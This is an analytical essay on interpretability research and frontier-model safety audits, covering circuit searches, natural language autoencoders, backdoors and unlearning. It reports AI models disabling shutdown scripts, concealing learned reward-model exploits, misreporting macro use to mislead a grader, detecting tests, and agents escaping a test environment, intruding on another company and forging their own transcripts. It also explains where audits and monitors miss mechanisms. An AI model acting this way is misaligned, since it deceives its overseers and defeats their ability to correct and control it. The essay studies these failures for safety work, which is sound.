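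Looking at components scales to much larger models than measuring what they do. Cammarata reports similar findings about neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, which is over 30 times the size of Qwen3-32B. Anyone who uses a gradient estimate on such a model has to assume that it works about as well as it did on the smaller ones.

### Studying what the tools can show

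Stephen Casper, who co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has long argued that researchers favour simple tasks that suit their methods and too rarely test those methods on practical problems. On this view, the neat circuits in the literature reflect researchers' choice of tasks and methods as much as they reflect the models. Researchers publish the circuits they can find, and a task with a clear template and a one-word answer is likely to have a compact circuit.

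A Google DeepMind team partly concedes this. The team thinks networks have some "prominent, legible structure" that drives their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. It believes interpretability's successes came from the legible structure and that the field has made little progress on the heuristics. The bracket study seems to have found some of those heuristics.

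One reply to the critics is that the methods and the circuits hold up beyond small models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and other DeepMind researchers applied activation patching to Chinchilla 70B and identified a small set of heads and MLP layers behind its answers to multiple-choice questions. They had mixed results in working out what the most important heads represent. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads gained and lost roles, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same.

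This is decent evidence that circuits in small models aren't just accidents of one training run. It is weaker evidence about what the searches miss. The Chinchilla study patched coarse components on one kind of question, and Tigges and colleagues found their circuits with EAP-IG on short templated tasks such as the John and Mary task. EAP-IG would miss a dormant backup head in both small and large models, so the results would still look consistent. Google DeepMind also no longer considers GPT-2 small a good place to start exploring, because it is too distant from frontier models and researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise.

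Quick estimates have let researchers study questions that exact sweeps could not reach. Attribution graphs cover far more pairs of features than anyone could patch, and Lindsey and colleagues used them to find the features for planned rhymes. Stability tests also depend on quick estimates. Méloux and colleagues repeated a search on 100 resampled datasets, which would take about 520 GPU-hours with ACDC for one task in GPT-2 small. Although quick estimates miss some mechanisms, they have made it possible to find out how unstable many published circuits are.

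### Closed models and clear stories

Limited compute and limited access to models are easy to confuse because both keep researchers from studying the largest systems. One investigation faced each limit separately. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a series of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. Sophisticated methods for examining the internals of such a large model were expensive, so the team began by reading its written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, and the team ended its investigation at that point.

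Another group, Palisade, then found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction. Google DeepMind could not properly investigate because those models are closed, and more compute would not have helped.

Researchers' wish for a clear story limits their findings even after they have paid for the compute. Marks and colleagues cut their agreement circuit down to what a person could label, and Lindsey and colleagues drew their case studies from the minority of prompts where the graphs made sense. For a well-funded team, the time people need to read the results may well be a tighter limit than GPU time.

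Researchers' taste in methods can also increase compute use. Google DeepMind describes a strong bias among interpretability researchers, including its own team, towards "exciting" and "fancy" methods when simple ones would do.

### Two teams change direction

Compute does not seem to have been the main obstacle to complete explanations, because the teams with the most of it gave up on them. Google DeepMind's team changed direction in 2025 and Anthropic's did so over the year to December 2026, after both had spent heavily on dictionaries.

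Google DeepMind cites disappointing results as a central reason. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, and later felt it had learned little about whether they were useful. Approximation error showed no sign of going away, and self-repair kept interventions on components from giving clean information. Meanwhile, models had started to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising that they are being tested.

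Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at detecting tests. Researchers computed a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers have worked on for years, did no better than this simple method.

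Nanda gives similar reasons in a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and doesn't include compute among them. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin says Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead" because of technical and practical barriers.

Resource demands play a minor role in Google DeepMind's account. The team sees no signs that models designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough for frontier use, and a footnote warns that complicated methods are especially burdensome on frontier models, where experiments are slower and take more compute. Resource demands influenced which methods the team tried first, as in the shutdown study, but poor results on practical tasks mattered more in its decision to change course.

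The new approach also has a selection effect. Researchers are supposed to start with the methods that are simplest and need the fewest resources, then move on once one works, so they may never look for a second mechanism behind the same behaviour. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability work now has to compete with methods that never look inside the model and don't have the same overhead. Interpretability work then survives only if it beats those methods, whether or not it adds to understanding. This worry seems fair for basic research but less convincing for urgent safety problems, where a method that works is worth having even if nobody fully understands why.

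Lindsey's first reason for Anthropic's change is that investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Reading a model's written reasoning may soon not be enough. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

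None of these reasons concerns compute, but they affect which low-compute methods researchers can rely on. Google DeepMind's shutdown study worked because Gemini's confusion appeared in what it wrote. If a model's confusion didn't appear in its writing, researchers would have to use the internal methods that the team had avoided because they required too much compute.

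## Safety audits of frontier models: what a missed mechanism would mean

An auditor may want to discover an unknown behaviour in an AI model, explain a known one, or show that the model lacks a particular behaviour. Interpretability can help with all three, but missing a mechanism undermines some of these goals much more than others.

Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms that make it flatter its users. If an auditor finds only one, they have still discovered the flattery and have a true but incomplete explanation of it. If they find neither and report that the model has no such mechanism, the report is false. A missed mechanism therefore directly disproves only a claim of absence. The incomplete explanation becomes dangerous if the developer disables the one known mechanism and announces that the flattery is gone, because that is also a claim of absence.

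### A model with a known secret

To find out whether an audit works, researchers need a model whose hidden behavior they already know. In 2025 Samuel Marks and other researchers made one, the variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that recommends chocolate in recipes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe its training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. (A reward model scores a language model's answers during training.) Some preferences were harmless, like recommending chocolate, and others were harmful, like not advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and to conceal this.

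To win this auditing game, an auditor must find the common cause of the model's habits, which is that the model has learned that they exploit errors in reward models. Finding a single habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes, is not enough.

Trenton Bricken and other researchers gave sparse autoencoders to AI agents that carried out the audit. The agents succeeded when the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents and failed when it didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating text. The failures are also what one would expect if the autoencoder had no feature for a rare concept.

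Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace the hidden goal to features in the model's representation of its "Assistant" persona, which revealed part of the mechanism. But a graph of the model writing a recipe is most useful to someone who already suspects that something is wrong with the recipe.

### Reading activations as text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried a different tool on the same model. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training minimises

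loss = average of ‖activation − activation rebuilt from the text‖²

This formula does not reward text for being true or readable. The text stays readable because both parts are first trained on summaries that Claude wrote, and because a penalty discourages them from drifting from ordinary language. The rebuilt activations account for 30% to 40% of the variance after this initial training and 60% to 80% after full training.

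For the audit, the researchers trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that did not include the invented documents. In a typical successful run, the auditing agent got the model to suggest chocolate, read the NLA's text for the reply, and found passages that described the suggestion as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the reward-model bias, and it did not reliably help the agents, whichever other tools they combined it with.

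The NLA had one advantage over the autoencoder. It started as a copy of the audited model, so it had whatever that model had learned about the Oxford study. This seems fair, because an auditor of a real model could also start from a copy.

Audit success rates were still low, at 12% to 15% with an NLA and under 3% without one (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, quoted in Machine Herald, 2026). The NLA makes an audit much more likely to find a problem, but an audit that finds nothing is still weak evidence that no problem exists. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden objective of this kind, and that the audit would detect it 14% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a hidden objective falls only to 0.86/(0.86 + 1), or 46%.

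Twenty audits would reduce the chance of missing the objective to about 5% if their failures were independent, but the failures are probably correlated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained this NLA just before the middle of the network, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs from two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual quirks but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model has no such hint about which layer to use, and could repeat the audit many times at the wrong layer without getting closer to finding the objective.

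Plain text search did well on this task. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found them almost at once. The NLA was close to a distraction for these agents. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they expected misbehaviour to come from the later stages and mostly searched there.

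NLAs also take a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours, not counting the practice stage. Reading a single activation then means generating about 500 tokens, so reading the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard this as roughly the practical limit. Agents often produce longer transcripts, so auditors have to choose which parts to read.

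### What Anthropic used before release

When developers release a new model, they publish a system card that reports the tests they ran. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) among the tools used to assess the model's alignment. The team also used NLAs, and three cases from its audits show how the team combined these tools.

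An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA text mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, which might have been a clue. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated prompts into English for the training data and forgotten to translate the replies, and they found examples of this in the data.

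In another case, Opus 4.6 was given an arithmetic problem to solve with a tool the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA text suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that an "ends in 91" feature from the question outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output. Here circuit tracing tested a specific hypothesis about one transcript, and missing a parallel path would not have made the conclusion about the model wrong.

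The third case comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. It had instructions not to use macros, but it used one anyway and added a variable to the script stating that it hadn't. NLA text described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about misleading one.

NLAs can invent details, so the text they produce needs checking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check only claims about the input, because nobody can look up whether the model was thinking about, for example, a grader.

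Models may behave better when they suspect a test, so auditors want to know when a model suspects one without saying so. The researchers checked for this indirectly by reading 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 reply and counting the reply as "aware" if the text for any of them mentioned a test. More than 5% of replies were counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced a suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%, or two of 50 conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. Rewriting the test prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

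On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA showed less awareness than the model's own writing. The model had expressed suspicion in a short passage of a reply thousands of tokens long, and the sampled tokens mostly missed that passage. If 20 tokens in a reply of 5,000 carry the signal, a random sample of 50 has only an 18% chance of including at least one of them.

Dictionary features take much less compute to read than NLA text, so developers can use them on far more transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, describes an automated pipeline that flagged training transcripts in which certain features were unusually active, at the 99th percentile. The pipeline found cases of manipulation and of bypassing security. One feature, labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" in the card, was active while the model proposed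 emptying some files as a way around deleting them.

In these audits, researchers mostly found problems by reading outputs and activations, and later used circuit tracing to explain a few of them. None of the cases depended on testing every component.

Outside investigators may have even less to work with. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't occur in METR's 91-page report. The investigators could not send the main model a prompt. The agents had also looked for ways to edit their own transcripts, and METR found small successful forgeries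 in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It would make little sense to ask for a more complete circuit search here, since nobody had examined the activations at all.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An auditor who also has an earlier version of the model can look at what changed. Shone and Dunlap did this by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the work, gives the design and the numbers.

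The test used 68 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Fifty-eight of them carried a hidden behaviour, such as a false belief or a secret word that the model hints at but never admits to, and ten were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor and knew nothing about how anyone had trained each model. It audited each of the 58 three times with each set of tools:

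| What the auditor could use | Correct verdicts out of 174 audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, and neuron readings | 75% |

One adapter made the model bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, yet the auditor with neuron readings identified it in all three attempts. Patching could not have identified it from these prompts, because it needs a prompt that triggers the behaviour. The comparison of neuron readings worked because the adapter's changes to the weights were present even when the prompt didn't mention 2027.

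We should not expect 75% on a frontier model with a problem that nobody planted. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model on one narrow topic biases its activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the topic, in models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. But they also found that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removes these traces, which they suspect come from overfitting. A behaviour that emerges gradually during a long and varied training run could be much harder to see, and there may be no earlier version of the model without the behaviour to compare with.

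### Does cheap localization make audits unsafe?

The worry behind much of the work on false negatives can be put as an argument:

1. To call a model safe, an auditor has to claim that it has no mechanism for some dangerous behaviour.
2. The auditor bases this claim on a search for components that cause the behaviour.
3. Searches that save compute miss redundant mechanisms and dormant backups.
4. A dangerous mechanism could be redundant or have a backup.
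5. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

Premise 3 is well supported, but the phrase "searches that save compute" slightly misidentifies the cause, because exact tests of single components in the intact model also miss dormant backups.

Nobody has measured how often premise 4 holds, but safety work itself could make it hold more often. If a developer repeatedly searches for a mechanism, disables what the search finds and trains the model further, any mechanism that survives is one the search couldn't find. This is speculation, but an auditor who uses the same search as the developer should probably take it seriously.

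Premise 2 is the weak one, at least as a description of current practice. Anthropic's auditors found their problems by reading, and METR's investigators had little besides transcripts. A more basic obstacle is that nobody can patch a dangerous behaviour until someone has got the model to produce it, so an auditor who has never seen a model deceive anyone has no deception to localize.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". A developer can support such a rating without claiming that the model has no dangerous mechanism, for example by showing that the model isn't capable enough to do the harm.

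A developer shouldn't offer a circuit search that found nothing harmful as evidence of safety, because the search may have missed a harmful mechanism. This possibility doesn't establish that low-compute localization methods make today's audits unsafe, but it will matter more if audits start to rely on circuit searches.

### Reading needs one copy, removal needs all of them

Redundancy can even help an auditor who only wants to detect something. Suppose a model represents a plan to deceive in *k* separate places, and a tool for reading activations recognises each with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

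chance of detecting the plan = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

chance of finding every copy = *p*^*k*

If a model holds three copies of a plan and an auditor with a reading tool has an independent chance *p* = 0.5 of finding each one, the auditor detects the plan 87.5% of the time but finds every copy only 12.5% of the time. Extra copies don't help a search that patches one component at a time. Any one copy is enough to produce the output (an OR relation), so patching a single copy changes nothing and each copy scores zero, whereas a reading tool can find a copy even if removing it wouldn't change the output.

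The benefit doesn't extend to a dormant backup, which has no activity to read. The copies may also fail together, for example if the dictionary has no feature for the plan or the NLA is at the wrong layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) can't put its trigger into words, in which case an NLA might miss a trigger that mechanistic methods could detect.

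Facts, for example, are readable but hard to remove. According to 新智元, for 15 of 18 test facts, Shone and Dunlap had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to delete each one. When they intervened on the neurons that help a model name García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered Borges instead. An auditor who checked only that the right answer was gone would have counted this as a success, though the model had plainly kept the information that the author was a famous Latin American writer.

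Backdoors are also hard to switch off. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested whether a probe direction built with Anthropic's published recipe for detecting backdoored models could also turn the backdoors off. In 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters, pushing the activations along this direction worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for the method.

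#### Unlearning

The largest body of evidence on removal comes from unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 models that others had trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. The usual test is WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Some of the models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

Shone and Dunlap then removed the answer letters A to D and compared the probability each model gave to the full text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning.

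They found that training had hidden the knowledge in two ways. In some models, cybersecurity text acts like a trigger that disrupts the model's internal computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test produced models of this kind. In other models, the answer forms in the middle layers, but late layers suppress it. Four unlearning methods did this by increasing the activity of neurons that are active on all text, by a factor of 3 to 50, or of hundreds in one method.

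The suppression was sometimes easy to undo. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the right answers rank first again. With two other unlearning methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Unlearning had left the knowledge spread out and added a fairly compact mechanism that suppressed it.

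This agrees with studies that did not examine the model's internals. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger reported fine-tuning an unlearned model on some of the facts it had supposedly lost, then testing it on other lost facts that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on the second set returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study with a similar result, in which models passed the standard tests but produced the supposedly forgotten information when the researchers changed the questions or used cleverer prompts.

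None of these unlearning methods started from a circuit, so the results aren't evidence against localization itself. But they show that a behavioural test is weak evidence of removal. Such a test could also mislead in the opposite direction if someone deleted only one path of a redundant mechanism, because the behaviour would continue and they might mistakenly conclude that the path wasn't involved.

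### What an auditor can do on a limited budget

Some audits will still need a circuit search, for instance when a developer says that it has found and disabled the cause of a dangerous behaviour. The auditor can't test every combination of components, but can cover the known blind spots for a fixed number of runs. With 100 prompt pairs, a reasonable plan might be:

| Step | What it can catch | Forward passes or equivalent |
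|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching in both directions | Redundant paths that are active on the clean prompts | 600 |
| Exact patches of the top 200 candidates | False positives | 20,000 |
| Remove the confirmed components together, then repeat the first step | Dormant backups | 600 |
| Patch 10,000 random groups of the remaining components | Large effects that the ranking missed | 10,000 |

This comes to about 31,000 passes. Patching each of the 2.3 million neurons in Llama-3.1-70B once per pair would take 230 million passes, over 7,000 times as many, and would still miss the backups. But the plan's third step works only if the second has confirmed most of the main path, and the bound from random groups assumes that effects roughly add up.

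The auditor should also measure how often the whole procedure fails by running it on copies of the model with planted mechanisms. If the procedure missed 10% of such mechanisms, it would find all of 30 planted ones only about 4% of the time, so finding all 30 is decent evidence that the miss rate is below 10%, but only for mechanisms like the planted ones. Some of these should have built-in backups, because the usual way of planting circuits discourages them. The training data should also include plenty of ordinary text, so that the mechanisms aren't too easy to detect, as Minder and colleagues' were. For a frontier model, making 30 such copies may well take more compute than the search.

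The auditor could then report, for example, that on the 100 prompt pairs tested, no single neuron outside the verified list changes the score by more than 0.2, and that the search found 27 of 30 planted mechanisms. This is a much narrower claim than "the model has no mechanism for deception", but readers can see what the audit covered and how much it might have missed.

If the developer claims to have removed knowledge from a model, the auditor should also try to recover it. Comparing answer probabilities takes almost no compute. Fine-tuning on a few of the deleted facts, as Deeb and Roger did, takes far less compute than tracing every path by which the model could recall them.

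### What an outside evaluation covered

The Opus 5.5 system card refers to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report for its view that the risk from misalignment is low. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before release, with ten business days of access and five tasks, to study how far the model could speed up AI research. It did not try to assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the published summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. The evaluation therefore does not provide a second opinion on whether the model has dangerous tendencies.

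Any argument that a model isn't capable enough to do serious harm will weaken as models improve. Developers would then have to rely more on evidence that a model has no dangerous tendencies. Missing a mechanism is most harmful when they rely on that evidence.
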